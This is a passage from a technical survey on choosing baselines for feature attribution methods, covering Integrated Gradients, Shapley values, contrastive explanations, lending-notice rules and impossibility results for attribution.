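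For the second purpose, Chen and colleagues took the activity of 1,000 genes in leukaemia patients and simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of them. They trained a Lasso model, which tends to keep one gene from a correlated group and drop the rest. Ranking the genes by conditional values recovered more of the 40 than ranking them by interventional values. A biologist looking for genes to study would want the conditional ranking, because which gene the Lasso model keeps from a group may be arbitrary. But interventional values did about as well with a model that spreads its weights over correlated genes. Fitting that model took seconds, while preparing the conditional calculation took six hours.

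In a third experiment, Chen and colleagues trained a model to predict death within five years from age, income, blood pressure and waist size. When they added body mass index to the features for the conditional calculation, it received credit even though the model had no access to it, and the other features received less. This is a risk for auditors because conditional credit depends partly on which features the analyst chooses to list.

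An audit of what a model relies on needs interventional values. The lender's model does not rely on group membership, and conditional values would wrongly suggest that it does. Conditional values are useful for an audit of a decision's correlates, which tests whether outcomes differ between groups, whatever the mechanism. In the lending example, they show that the district acts as a substitute for group membership, which the interventional value of zero would hide. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that a plain correlation analysis can also find such substitutes.

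An auditor can also compute both conditional and interventional credit, as *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) did for predictions from US census data. A feature with conditional credit but no interventional credit probably correlates with something the model uses.

### Baselines with a neutral prediction

Newer proposals try to make the choice of population less arbitrary. *Canonical Integrated Gradients* (Hentschel, 2026) starts from the question of why the model predicts f(x) rather than a neutral value, f₀. This neutral value is the average outcome for a model that predicts a number, and the frequency of each class for a classifier. Many inputs can produce the neutral prediction, and Hentschel uses all of them as baselines, weighted in proportion to how common they are.

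Few examples have exactly that prediction, so the method gives each training example a weight that shrinks as its prediction moves away from f₀. It adjusts the weights slightly so that the weighted average prediction is exactly f₀, then averages Integrated Gradients over the weighted examples. Unlike conditional Shapley values, this does not require a model of how the features depend on each other.

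Hentschel illustrates the method with f = (x₁ − 1)² + x₂, where both features vary around an average of 0 with a standard deviation of 1. The average prediction is 2, but the prediction for the average input (0, 0) is only 1. At the input (3, 0), where the score is 4, Hentschel's formulas give:

| Baselines | Average score of baselines | Credit to x₁ | Credit to x₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| The average input | 1 | 3 | 0 |
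| All data (Expected Gradients) | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Inputs with a neutral prediction | 2 | 2.44 | −0.44 |

The scores in the last two rows sum to the same total but divide it differently. Inputs with a neutral prediction tend to have an above-average x₂, so an input with an average x₂ gets a negative score for it. Hentschel regards this as real structure in the model. It also clearly shows that the scores depend on the baseline population, since x₂ goes from irrelevant to harmful when the baselines change.

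The choice between realistic baseline populations matters less to an auditor who summarises a model over thousands of cases than to one who has to explain a single rejection. On small images of handwritten digits, the average importance of each pixel was almost the same with Hentschel's baselines and with Expected Gradients, with a correlation of 0.989. The correlation of each with a black baseline was lower, at about 0.75. But for individual images, the two methods agreed on the most important pixel only about 55% of the time. In a model of house prices, the overall rankings were nearly identical, but the top feature differed in 17 to 20% of houses.

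The neutral value comes from a data set, although Hentschel writes that all baselines other than the neutral one "incorporate additional information". If a lender approves 90% of applicants in one region and 40% in another, the neutral prediction differs between the regions, and so do the baselines. A neutral prediction can also come from an input with strong evidence that cancels out, such as a very high income with very high debts. Hentschel accepts using other populations for other questions, such as accepted applicants to explain why the lender rejected someone.

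### A reference among predictions

*FRInGe* defines its baseline by what the model should predict there, which is the same probability for every class, rather than by choosing a population of inputs. The method starts at the real input and alters it in small steps so that the predictions move towards equal probabilities by the shortest route, under a standard measure of distance between probability distributions. It adds up the gradients along the way and uses the final altered input as the baseline.

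An even spread of probability across classes is still a choice, and it differs from Hentschel's. For a disease that affects 1% of patients, Hentschel's neutral prediction is 1% and an even spread is 50%. A predicted risk of 20% is above Hentschel's reference but below the even spread, so an auditor could be explaining either a high risk or a low one. *FRInGe* describes its reference as "problem-dependent" and allows other references, such as a tie between two chosen classes.

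The altered input also often fails to reach the reference. On one network with 1,000 classes, the average endpoint was roughly as uncertain as an even guess among 90 of them. The attributions still sum to the difference in output between the input and this endpoint, so completeness does not show that the model was undecided there. The endpoint also depends on limits to the step size and a preference for smooth images. These settings replace the choice of population, and they are harder for an outsider to assess than a list of baseline examples.

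*FRInGe* was compared with ten other methods on six image networks. On five of them, the sizes of its attributions best matched the changes in the model's confidence as parts of the image were restored. A method based on blurring did best on ordinary insertion and deletion tests, possibly because those tests also used blur. *FRInGe* took 44 to 319 seconds per image and was not tested on language models.

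### Letting a language model supply the alternatives

For text, the model itself can supply plausible replacements. Shilpika, Graziani and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models*, score a token by comparing the probability of the model's response to the full prompt with its probability when that token could have been anything:

A = log [ P(response | prompt) / Σ P(response | prompt with token t) · w(t) ]

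The sum runs over every token t in the vocabulary, including the real one. The weight w(t) is the probability that t appears in that position, given the rest of the prompt. Language models normally predict a token only from what comes before it. To account for the later words too, the researchers multiply the probability of t after the earlier words by the probability of the later words after t, then scale the results to sum to 1.

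Suppose the response has a probability of 0.6 with the real token and 0.1 with any other. If the model gives the real token a probability of 50%, the response's average probability is 0.35 and the score is log(0.6/0.35), or about 0.54. If the model gives the real token a probability of 99%, the score is about 0.01, even though replacing the token would change the response's probability just as much. The method therefore gives scores near zero to words that are easy to guess from the rest of the prompt.

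This is a conditional method, but it errs in a different direction from conditional Shapley values. It removes one token at a time and keeps all the others, so a token that has no effect on the response gets exactly zero, but a token that does have an effect can also get zero. In the lending example, the group would get zero because the model ignores it. The district would also get zero, even though it determines the score, because the group reveals the district. Since the method scores each token separately, its scores need not sum to any particular total.

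Shilpika and colleagues tested eight small models, the largest with 1.7 billion parameters, on seven prompts. One prompt began with the label "Passage" and asked when the Cassini space probe was launched. In a Llama model, the second half of that label had a negative score, which means the response would have been more likely with other tokens in its place. When the researchers replaced the label with "Sentence", the model's muddled reply became clear, which supports the score in that case. The method takes a lot of computation because it tries every token in the vocabulary at every position, though the researchers suggest limiting it to the most likely tokens.

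The method is described as parameter-free because the analyst has no settings to choose. However, it still compares each token with a reference population, which is the text the model has learned to predict. In a prompt about a police officer, the Llama model assigned much higher probabilities to "customs" and "security" than to "police". The score for "police" therefore mostly reflects the effect of his being a police officer rather than a customs officer or a security guard. An auditor might have wanted a comparison with a burglar instead. Two models can also predict different words in the same position, so a token can score higher in one than in the other even if both would respond identically to every possible replacement.

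## The case for choosing the baseline to fit the question

An auditor might compare the police officer with a burglar rather than a customs officer because the two comparisons answer different questions, not because the burglar is a more neutral baseline. Either comparison could be the right one. Some researchers conclude that looking for a neutral baseline is a mistake. In their view, every explanation answers a question of the form "why this rather than that?", and the baseline is the "that".

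People explain things to each other by contrast, according to a 2019 review by Miller cited in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020), which traces the point to work by Lipton in 1990. *Explaining NLP Models via Minimal Contrastive Editing (MiCE)* (2020) gives the example of a model that reads a letter and must work out how Ann and her children will travel. If someone asks why it answered "by train" and not "on foot", a good reply is that the writer plans to meet them at the train station.

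### Choosing the comparison group

Merrick and Taly (2019), in *The Explanation Game*, applied this idea to Shapley values. They think the person who wants the explanation should choose the baselines deliberately. If grading software gives a student's work a B+, the student probably wants to know why it didn't get an A−, so the baselines should be submissions that got an A−. Using all submissions would include failing work, which is irrelevant to that question.

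In their procedure, the analyst first formulates a question that defines a group of reference inputs, then computes Shapley values against each member of the group separately, and finally summarises the results. They tried it on a model that predicts loan defaults, using a borrower who had a high income but whose risk score of 0.28 was too high for acceptance. In this example, a positive attribution means that the feature raised the risk score.

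| Comparison group | Average score | Recently opened accounts | Address | Debt-to-income ratio | Credit score | Income |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All applicants | 0.14 | 0.10 | 0.03 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Accepted applicants | 0.05 | 0.11 | 0.04 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.02 |

Apart from rounding, each row adds up to the gap between 0.28 and the group's average. Recently opened accounts rank first in both rows. The upper row suggests that debt, credit score and income played no part in the rejection, while the lower row shows that all three counted against the borrower. The lender accepted only 15% of applicants, so most of the upper row's group were rejected too, and that row mainly explains how this borrower differs from other rejected people.

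Computing the values one reference at a time also shows when an average is misleading. In a model of hourly bicycle rentals, the hour of the day had an average attribution of only 3 for a prediction of 210 rentals, but it had the largest attribution in over 60% of the individual comparisons. It raised the prediction against some references and lowered it against others, and these effects cancelled out. The average was also unstable, with a 95% confidence interval from −36 to 15 when 100 references were chosen at random. Merrick and Taly suggest grouping references that give similar attributions and reporting each group separately.

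A clear question can also settle which mix of baselines to use. When Bardhan and colleagues weighted their ten background processes equally, they were asking what distinguishes the hypothetical quark from an even mixture of known processes. If the processes are weighted by frequency, the question becomes what distinguishes the quark from the mixture the collider actually produces. Jet masses can matter for the first question and not for the second, so the two rankings can differ without contradicting each other.

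### Baselines from the opposite class

People often want to know why a classifier chose one class rather than another. *GANMEX* (Shih, Tien and Karnin, 2021) uses the example of a model that sorts apples, oranges and bananas. A round shape is a good reason to call a fruit an apple, but not to call it an apple rather than an orange. An explanation of that choice should point to the colour.

A common way to explain why a model chose one class over another is to attribute the difference between their probabilities. Shih and colleagues argue that this fails with a blank baseline. Along the line from a black image to a photograph of an apple, the probability of "orange" stays close to zero, so it contributes almost nothing to the attributions. The answer to "why apple and not orange?" is then nearly the same as the answer to "why apple?". In their tests, attributions from an all-zero baseline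 barely changed when they changed the second class. The argument depends on explaining probabilities, because the logit for "orange" can change a great deal while its probability stays near zero.

Their solution is to compare the input with the most similar realistic image of the other class. The ideal baseline minimises

‖x − x′‖ − log R(x′) − log S_B(x′)

where the first term is the distance from the input, R(x′) is the probability that the image is realistic, and S_B(x′) is the probability that the model under study assigns to class B. In practice, an image generator learns to produce such baselines. To explain why a handwritten digit is a 0 and not a 6, it keeps the C-shaped stroke on the left, erases the top right and closes the lower loop. The attributions then fall on the strokes that would have to change. The shared strokes get no credit, as they should, because they can't explain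 the difference between the digits.

Shih and colleagues tested this on photographs made by pasting objects onto background scenes. Each combination of object and scene was a separate class, so only the scene distinguishes two classes that share an object. The table gives the average attribution per pixel in the part of the image that two classes share, divided by the average in the part that differs, so lower is better.

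| Baseline | Only the object differs | Only the scene differs |
|---|---|---|
| All zeros | 0.71 | 2.44 |
| Nearest training image of the other class | 0.85 | 1.25 |
| Random training images of the other class | 0.61 | 1.07 |
| Generated image of the other class | 0.46 | 1.03 |

When the two classes differed only in the scene, the zero baseline gave the shared object more than twice as much attribution per pixel as the scene. Using random images of the other class as baselines removed most of this error, and generated baselines were only slightly better. Even with generated baselines, the object received as much attribution per pixel as the scene, although it could not distinguish the classes.

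A generator also adds a second model to the explanation. Shih and colleagues trained one version without using the classifier under study, and its baselines looked much like the others. But when they replaced the classifier's weights with random numbers, neither these baselines nor the attributions changed, so the explanations did not depend on what the classifier had learned. The version trained with the classifier passed this check.

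In *Contrastive Integrated Gradients*, Vu, Vo and colleagues (2025) compared tissue slides that contain a tumour with patches from slides that don't. They rejected the usual baselines because their models work on embeddings of the patches. A vector of zeros may have an unintended meaning among embeddings, the average of the data leans towards the most common class, and a random patch may come from the same class as the input. A baseline of healthy tissue fits the question a pathologist would ask about what makes a slide look cancerous.

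Their experiments don't show that healthy tissue is a better baseline, though, because every method that needed a baseline used the same one. On slides of breast cancer that had spread to the lymph nodes, ordinary Integrated Gradients scored 0.891 on a test of how quickly the top-ranked patches led one of the classifiers to the right diagnosis. Plain gradients, which use no baseline, scored 0.893. The new method scored 0.950, but unlike Integrated Gradients, it explains the squared distance between the model's logits for the input and for the baseline. That distance is the same whether the logits moved towards "tumour" or away from it, so an auditor who needs to know the direction has to check it separately.

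### Contrasting two outputs

The contrast can also be between outputs. Yin and Neubig (2022), in *Interpreting Language Models with Contrastive Explanations*, asked why GPT-2, an early language model, continues "Can you stop the dog from" with "barking". Ordinary attribution methods usually give the most credit to the last word, "from", because it calls for a verb ending in "-ing". That doesn't explain why the model predicts "barking" rather than another such verb. The credit goes to "dog" when "barking" is compared with "crying", and to "stop" when it is compared with "walking", since people usually ask someone to stop something unpleasant.

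The method replaces the score of one token with the difference between the scores of two tokens. To measure a word's effect, the analyst can erase it and subtract the drop in the alternative's score from the drop in the chosen token's score. Suppose that erasing "from" lowers the logits of both "barking" and "crying" by 4, while erasing "dog" lowers "barking" by 3 and "crying" by 0.5. If the question is only about "barking", "from" scores 4 and "dog" scores 3, but if it is about "barking" instead of "crying", "from" scores 0 and "dog" scores 2.5.

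Yin and Neubig tested this on sentences where grammar determines the right word. In "Many teenagers were helping themselves", "teenagers" rules out "herself". The contrastive scores generally ranked the deciding word higher than the ordinary scores did, and the ordinary scores didn't always do better than random numbers. This supports the method if the model relies on the same word a grammarian would.

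Ten graduate students also guessed which of two words GPT-2 had preferred, making 4,000 guesses in total. They were right 61.4% of the time without an explanation, 64.0% with one gradient-based method, and 65.6% with the contrastive version of that method. For erasure, the contrastive version raised accuracy only slightly, from 63.1% to 64.6%, but it raised the share of explanations that students called useful much more, from 46.5% to 64.9%.

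Comparing two outputs still requires a baseline. Yin and Neubig erase a word by setting its embedding to zero, so their full question is why the model prefers "barking" to "crying" given "dog" rather than a blank. An analyst could keep the same two outputs and compare "dog" with "baby" instead. This would change the baseline x′ but not f, which depends on the second output.

### The Attribution Contract

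For a model that writes whole sentences, the analyst must specify more than two outputs and a baseline. Nguyen therefore proposes that every attribution come with an Attribution Contract, a statement of the question it answers. The table shows the contract's five parts for a model that has translated "The dog is black" as "Le chien est noir". The analyst wants to know which English words led to "noir".

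| Part | What it specifies | In this example |
|---|---|---|
| Score | The number to explain | The log-probability of "noir" |
| Held fixed | What keeps its real value throughout | "Le chien est" |
| Output | The piece of text to explain | "noir" |
| Generation process | How the model gets from prompt to output | One token at a time, from left to right |
| Eligible features | What can receive credit | The tokens of the prompt |

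Under this contract, the answer is "black". If the analyst instead holds nothing fixed, so that the French words can also receive credit, most of the credit goes to "Le chien est", because the beginning of a sentence is a strong clue to its next word. This answer is also correct, but it addresses a different question. Under a third contract, the analyst could ask which English words explain the whole French sentence.

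Confusing these questions can lead a developer to fix the wrong thing. Suppose a model invents a fact while summarising a document, and the attributions fall mostly on the words it had just written. The developer might conclude that the document played no part. Nguyen calls this the self-attribution fallacy. To find out whether a passage in the document led the model to invent the fact, the developer has to hold the earlier part of the summary fixed and attribute only to the document.

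Nguyen tested how much these choices matter by having OLMoE-1B-7B, a mixture-of-experts model, answer the first 120 questions in the Natural Questions validation set in at most 16 tokens each. Nguyen used Integrated Gradients with all-zero embeddings as the baseline. Holding the already generated words fixed changed about half of the five highest-ranked prompt tokens, and the new ranking of the prompt tokens had a correlation of only 0.63 with the old one.

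The choice between logit, log-probability and probability had a similar effect, as the earlier correlations of 0.47 to 0.62 show. The log-probability and the probability agreed least, even though one is just the logarithm of the other. The reason lies in the gradients. If z_t is the logit of token t and p_t its probability, then

∇ log p_t = ∇z_t − Σ_j p_j ∇z_j

∇p_t = p_t ∇ log p_t

where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. A prompt token that raises every logit equally gets credit when the analyst explains the logit, but none when the analyst explains the log-probability, which measures how the answer fares against all its rivals. The second equation shows that the probability and the log-probability rank features identically at any single point. They come apart in Integrated Gradients because it averages over the line from the baseline, and explaining the probability gives little weight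 to points where the answer is still unlikely.

Some of the disagreement may also be numerical error, since this is the model on which Integrated Gradients left such large residuals. But the equations show that the rankings can differ even when the computation is exact. Part of the choice disappears when the analyst contrasts two tokens, because

log p_a − log p_b = z_a − z_b

so logits and log-probabilities then give the same attributions. A difference between two probabilities can still give others.

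The contract leaves most of the baseline unspecified. Holding a token fixed determines part of it, because Nguyen gives the baseline that token's real embedding, which makes the token's attribution zero. But for the eligible tokens, two analysts could agree on all five parts of the contract and still compare the prompt with different things, such as a blank and another document. The contract therefore needs a separate entry for the baseline. Nguyen also leaves the analyst to choose which contract suits a particular purpose.

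### Reasons for refusing credit

In US credit law, the choice of baseline can affect the reasons a lender gives a rejected applicant. Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, entitles rejected applicants to the specific reasons for the refusal. *Comment for 1002.9*, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's official commentary, describes two ways for a lender with a credit scoring system to find them. The lender can look for the factors on which the applicant fell furthest below the average of people who scored at or just above the pass mark, or furthest below the average of all applicants. The lender can also use any other method with "substantially similar" results to either.

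These rules are still current. The latest amendments to Regulation B took effect on 21 July 2026. According to GAO (2026), a report by the audit office of Congress, they cover disparate impact, the discouragement of applicants and special purpose credit programs. The CFPB's own summary in *12 CFR Part 1002* covers the same three subjects and doesn't mention the reasons for a refusal.

Suppose that a lender adds up points for three factors and requires 100 to pass. An applicant has 80.

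| Factor | Applicant | Average, barely approved | Shortfall | Average, all applicants | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 40 | 45 | 5 | 60 | 20 |
| Second | 30 | 42 | 12 | 35 | 5 |
| Third | 10 | 14 | 4 | 18 | 8 |
| Total | 80 | 101 | 21 | 113 | 33 |

The second factor is the main reason for the refusal when the comparison is with barely approved applicants, but it ranks last when the comparison is with all applicants, and the first factor becomes the main reason. Because the points are added together, each shortfall is the factor's Shapley value with the sign reversed, using the group averages as the baseline. Both columns satisfy completeness, and both methods are lawful, although their results are not substantially similar.

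A blank baseline would give no reasons for the refusal, because the applicant's 40, 30 and 10 points all count in favour of approval when compared with zero on every factor. Both lawful comparisons explain the refusal, but neither is advice on how to pass next time, since 20 extra points on any factor would be enough.

The commentary also requires a lender's reasons to relate only to factors that the system actually scored. This would rule out naming a feature that receives conditional Shapley credit only because it correlates with a scored factor.

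### Choosing the question to get the answer

Critics can object that an analyst who is free to choose the question can also choose the answer. A lender that wants to avoid citing the first factor could compute both columns and report the one that puts the second factor at the top. The applicant would have no way of noticing, because under the commentary the lender need not explain in the notice how or why a factor counted against the applicant, and nothing in the commentary requires the lender to name the comparison group.

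The usual reply is that the analyst should state the question before computing anything. Merrick and Taly put formulating the question first, partly because the choice of references should follow from what someone wants to know. Nguyen's contract makes the choices explicit, so readers can see what has been explained and check whether it matches the claim.

Stating the question first prevents an analyst from picking the most convenient of several finished results, but it doesn't help if the analyst can predict them. A lender knows its own averages and can tell in advance which comparison will highlight which factor for a given applicant. A stronger safeguard is to fix one question for all cases. If the lender always compares rejected applicants with barely approved ones, some of its notices will cite factors it would prefer to omit.

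Another safeguard is to let the person who needs the explanation choose the baseline. *Rational Shapley Values* (2021) assumes that people who ask about a prediction have some other outcome in mind, and treats the reference distribution as a choice that should reflect it. A rejected applicant usually has approval in mind, but an auditor may want to compare two applicants whom the lender treated differently, or the same applicant before and after a change in the model. The lender's standard comparison covers neither case, so the auditor needs enough access to the model to run their own.

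## The case that attribution scores cannot establish reliance

An auditor may be unable to tell from attributions whether a model relies on a feature, even if they can run any comparison and use a baseline that fits the question. This problem can arise in a model with only one feature.

Suppose a model f has one feature, with a baseline of 0 and an input of 1, and that f(0) = 0 and f(1) = 1. Completeness requires the attributions to sum to f(1) − f(0), so the feature's attribution is 1. The table shows three such models and how the output of each changes when the feature rises slightly above 1.

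| Model | Attribution | Slope at the input | Output at x = 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| x² | 1 | 2 | 1.21 |
| The smaller of 2x and 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 4x − 3x² | 1 | −2 | 0.77 |

Raising the feature increases the first model's output, doesn't change the second's and lowers the third's. An attribution of zero is no more informative. If a model outputs the larger of x and 1 − x, its output is 1 at both the baseline (x = 0) and the input (x = 1). The feature's attribution is therefore 0, although raising the feature above 1 would raise the output.

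Switching to another attribution method doesn't help. In *Feature Attribution from First Principles*, Taimeskhanov and Garreau (2025) consider models that use only one of their features. They prove that if a method's scores must sum to f(x) − f(x′) and ignored features must score zero, the remaining feature receives the whole difference. They conclude that these two requirements, though intuitive, are "overly restrictive".

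### The impossibility theorem

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, extended this problem to models with many features. The journal PNAS published their theorem in 2024. It makes four assumptions:

- The attribution method is complete.
- The method is linear. If a model adds up separate functions of each feature, each feature gets the attribution that its own function would give it.
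- The user wants to know how the model behaves near the input, and at least some of the baselines lie outside that range.
- The class of possible models is rich. Whatever behaviour the user has in mind near the input, the class includes models that behave that way there and follow straight lines elsewhere.

Integrated Gradients and interventional Shapley values are both linear, and both are complete for most models. ReLU networks are a rich enough class because they can reproduce any piecewise linear function.

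Bilodeau and colleagues treat reading an attribution as a hypothesis test. Suppose a user wants to know whether the output rises or falls as a feature increases near the input. The user sees only the attributions and applies some rule to them, which may include tossing a coin. The rule's specificity is its probability of correctly answering "rising", taken for whichever rising model it handles worst. Its sensitivity is the same for "falling" and the worst falling model. The theorem proves that, for every possible rule,

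specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

In the theorem, "no better than random guessing" means that no way of reading the attributions can achieve a specificity and sensitivity that sum to more than 1. A coin toss already reaches 1, with 0.5 for each, and so does always answering "falling", with a specificity of 0 and a sensitivity of 1.

The proof changes the model away from the input. Suppose the input is 1, the baseline is 0 and the user asks about values from 0.9 to 1.1. In that range, a rising model outputs x and a falling model outputs 2 − x, so both output 1 at the input. Below 0.9, each model follows a straight line from its value at 0.9 to an output of 1 at the baseline. Both attributions are then zero, so any rule based only on the attributions must treat the two models alike. If the rule outputs "falling" with probability h, it is right about the falling model with probability h and about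 the rising one with probability 1 − h. Bilodeau and colleagues show that such a pair exists for any two behaviours the user might want to tell apart.

The plain gradient can answer this question if the range is small enough, because it measures the slope at the input and does not use a baseline. The sceptics therefore object to the use of a baseline, which was part of the original argument for Integrated Gradients. A baseline does deal with flat regions, but it also lets the model's behaviour far from the input affect the attribution.

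### Typical models

A worst case may be rare, so Bilodeau and colleagues also looked at averages. They took the models axⁿ − x, with n fixed at 2 or more and the coefficient a drawn from a normal distribution centred on 0, and compared the sign of the attribution at x = 1 with the sign of the slope there. For a range of baseline distributions, the signs differ in 25% to 50% of the models. For example, let n = 2 and spread the baselines evenly from −1.5 to 1.5. The attribution is then 0.25a − 1 and the slope is 2a − 1, so the signs differ when a is between 0.5 and 4, which happens in about 31% of the models.

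They then tested neural networks on five standard tabular data sets and three image data sets, training ten networks on each. For 20 examples per network, they measured how the model's output changed when one feature moved by up to 10% of its range. They checked if the attributions could predict whether raising the feature would increase the output more than lowering it would, and whether the output was unusually sensitive to the feature.

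Integrated Gradients and SHAP were close to random guessing in almost every experiment. On the tabular data, three methods that use only the model's behavior near the input sometimes did much better. These were plain gradients; SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the input; and LIME, which fits a simple model to the outputs for nearby inputs. On images, every method was close to random guessing.

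The image results are less relevant to audits than the tabular ones, because the tests treated single pixels as features and auditors usually look at whole regions. A baseline that set every feature to its minimum generally worked better than one that set every feature to zero, but both were often near chance, and the researchers knew no way to tell in advance which would be better.

The proposed alternative is to run the model on many altered inputs. One example tests whether a 5% change in ten pixels of a watermark can change the output by more than 1%. If the output can't change faster than the input, roughly 20,000 runs detect such an effect over 90% of the time, with no false alarms. The number of runs needed grows exponentially with the number of features.

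### Shortcuts that nobody is looking for

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, studied a more realistic audit, in which an engineer receives a medical model that relies on a hospital's tag in the corner of an X-ray. They trained networks on X-rays of hands and knees and on photographs of dogs, adding a cue (a tag, stripes or a blurred background) to the training images of one class. A network counted as relying on the cue if adding it to other images moved more than 85% of them into that class. The figure was below 10% for the control networks.

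Attributions highlighted the tag in images that contained it, but often did so for the control networks too. The researchers compared each map with an ideal one that showed only the tag, on a scale where 1 means identical. For Integrated Gradients on dog photographs, the similarity was 0.79 when the network relied on the tag and 0.77 when it did not. The gap was wider for hand X-rays (0.67 versus 0.46). None of the methods reliably revealed that a network relied on the blurred background.

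The researchers also asked 200 people how likely they were to recommend a dog-breed model for use, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). For models that relied on a shortcut, the median answer was 4 with no explanation and 3 with SmoothGrad maps, whether or not the participants knew which shortcuts to look for. The maps made people more cautious, but not enough to reject the model. This part of the study didn't include Integrated Gradients.

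Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, argue that the similarity measure is hard to interpret. In one of their tests, maps of pure noise scored 0.965, while perfect maps scored 1. They instead trained a classifier to tell from a heat map alone whether the network behind it relied on a shortcut. On simple images of shapes, the classifier was right 72% to 83% of the time for networks it had not seen, compared with 50% for guessing.

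Heat maps can therefore contain information about reliance that people often can't see. But the classifier had learned from 70 networks that used the shortcut and 70 that did not, and an auditor looking for an unknown shortcut has no such examples. Both studies used images. For text, Adebayo and colleagues point to a 2021 study by Bastings and colleagues, which found that a method's success depended on the task, the shortcut and the data.

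### What completeness is worth

Sundararajan and colleagues value completeness as a sanity check that a method accounts for the whole output. Completeness also lets them report contributions as shares of a prediction. In one of their chemistry models, pairs of bonded atoms contributed 46% of the prediction for a molecule, and all other pairs contributed −3%.

Interpretability researchers disagree about whether completeness is worth having. Critics see no need for attributions to sum to a particular total, and no reason to care about the model's slope at the baseline. Some doubt that any sensible method can be complete, whether it divides a model's output or the responsibility for a decision. Defenders reply that attributions need a fixed total to be properly normalised, and that unbounded numbers can hardly be called attributions.

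The two sides also disagree about which method requires less computation. Replacing one feature with its baseline value takes a single run of the model, which is less computation than Integrated Gradients requires. With thousands of features, however, Integrated Gradients can require less, because each gradient calculation covers all of them at once.

Normalisation makes attributions easier to compare, but it doesn't make them accurate. In *Soft Local Completeness* (ICCV 2025), Weiss Haddad, Barkan and colleagues point out that any set of scores can be made complete by multiplying them all by the same number, provided they don't sum to zero. This works even for a map that gives every pixel the same score. They add that several respected methods are not complete, and conclude that completeness is neither necessary nor sufficient for a good explanation.

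One proposed method applies a relaxed form of completeness to parts of the image. It replaces random patches with the baseline, a black image, and runs the model on what remains visible. The attributions of the visible pixels should sum to the model's output for that partial image minus its output for the black one. Usually no scores can meet this requirement for every set of patches at once, so the method looks for the scores that come closest.

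The gaps can reveal interactions that complete attributions hide. Suppose that a prompt contains two instructions, each of which reverses the answer key. The model's score is 1 when exactly one is present and 0 otherwise. The Shapley value gives both instructions zero, since each raises the score when added first and lowers it when added second. Yet deleting either one changes the output. Under the relaxed version, each instruction alone should score 1 and the two scores should sum to 0, which is impossible. The best compromise is ½ each, which leaves the sum off by 1. This gap is a sign that separate scores don't describe this model.

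### The residual as a check on the arithmetic

Completeness has a more modest use as a check on numerical accuracy. *A Polynomial Architecture-Attribution Co-Design Framework for Exact Aumann-Shapley Attribution in GNNs* (2026) proves that, for a model whose slope changes continuously, the residual of Integrated Gradients equals the error in adding up the gradients. A large residual therefore means the analyst needs more points along the line.

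The number of points needed varies widely. In *Revealing Pathway Interactions in Network Computations with Complete Path Contribution* (2026), the residual of an image model started below 1% of the output change and fell quickly with more points. In *Self-Critique and Refinement for Faithful Natural Language Explanations* (2025), the residuals of three language models settled at around 500 points, and the researchers used 1,000 for a fourth.

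A small residual doesn't guarantee that the individual attributions are accurate, because their errors can cancel. For example, the exact attributions for f = a³ − b³ are 1 and −1 when the baseline is (0, 0) and the input is (1, 1). If the analyst uses only the gradient at the input, the computed attributions are 3 and −3. Both pairs sum to zero, which matches the change in f, so the residual is zero even though each computed attribution is three times its exact value.

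The check also depends on the method. *IG-Lens* (2026), which divides a language model's output among its layers, adds up the actual change in output over each step instead of estimating it from gradients. The total is exact even with one step, so it can't show whether there are enough steps. In contrast, the method in *Causal Integrated Gradients* (2026) had a median residual about 20 times that of ordinary Integrated Gradients on a biological data set. The paper explains this by an extra approximation and doesn't treat it as a sign of worse attributions.

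Checking that attributions were calculated correctly also doesn't show that they found the right evidence. *XU-RS* (2026), a study of language models, states that its synthetic data can support tests of the calculation but "cannot establish reliable recovery of meaningful evidence".

### Large residuals and useful rankings

Using more points doesn't always shrink the residual. In Nguyen's mixture-of-experts model, it stayed large because the model kept switching between sub-networks, or "experts", along the line. Extra points can't remove such a residual. For example, if a function's output is x when x is below 0.5 and x + 2 from there on, the output rises by 3 between 0 and 1. But the slope is 1 on both sides of the jump, so Integrated Gradients attributes only 1, leaving a residual of 2 however many points the analyst uses.

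This problem can occur even in a continuous model. Lerma and Lucas cite Cantor's staircase, a continuous function that climbs from 0 to 1 although its slope is zero almost everywhere, so the attribution is zero. This refutes the original claim that completeness holds for every continuous function with a slope almost everywhere, though standard ReLU networks don't behave like the staircase.

To test whether switching between experts caused the residual, Nguyen made the model use the experts it had chosen for the real input at every point along the line. The median residual fell from 121% to 37% with 50 points and from 47% to 17% with 200. With 200 points, the residual fell on 57 of 60 questions. Switching was therefore the main cause, though not the only one. Freezing the choice of experts also changes what the attributions explain. In the simple function, it means using x + 2 along the whole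 line, which removes the residual but also leaves out the jump that produced most of the change in output.

Even without freezing, the rankings were useful. They beat random orderings for 91% of the generated tokens in deletion tests and for 78% in insertion tests. Smaller residuals went with only slightly better rankings. The correlation between residual size and the ranking's advantage over random order was −0.26 for deletion and −0.22 for insertion.

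This is possible because a ranking depends on the order of the attributions and the residual depends on their sum. The table shows a model that adds the effects of three parts of a prompt.

| | Part A | Part B | Part C | Sum | Residual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True effect | 10 | 5 | 1 | 16 | – |
| Scores that are all too small | 4 | 2 | 0.4 | 6.4 | 60% |
| Equal scores | 5.33 | 5.33 | 5.33 | 16 | 0% |

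The scores in the middle row rank the parts correctly, although they leave most of the output unaccounted for. An auditor who rejected every attribution with a large residual would discard these more useful scores and keep those in the bottom row, which add up to the output but do not rank the parts.

Random order is a low standard, however. A ranking could beat it by placing the main words of a question above its punctuation, without showing which of those words the model relies on most. The 91% also measures only how often the ranking beat random order, not by how much.

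### Replies to the theorem

Defenders of attribution can fairly point to two limits of the theorem. First, it describes a worst case. One awkward pair of models is enough to defeat a rule, but an auditor has a particular trained model, and training may rarely produce such pairs. Second, the theorem assumes that the user knows only the model's attributions and general class. If the auditor also knows that the model is linear, the attributions do reveal its behaviour. However, the experiments with trained networks suggest that the problem is common in practice.

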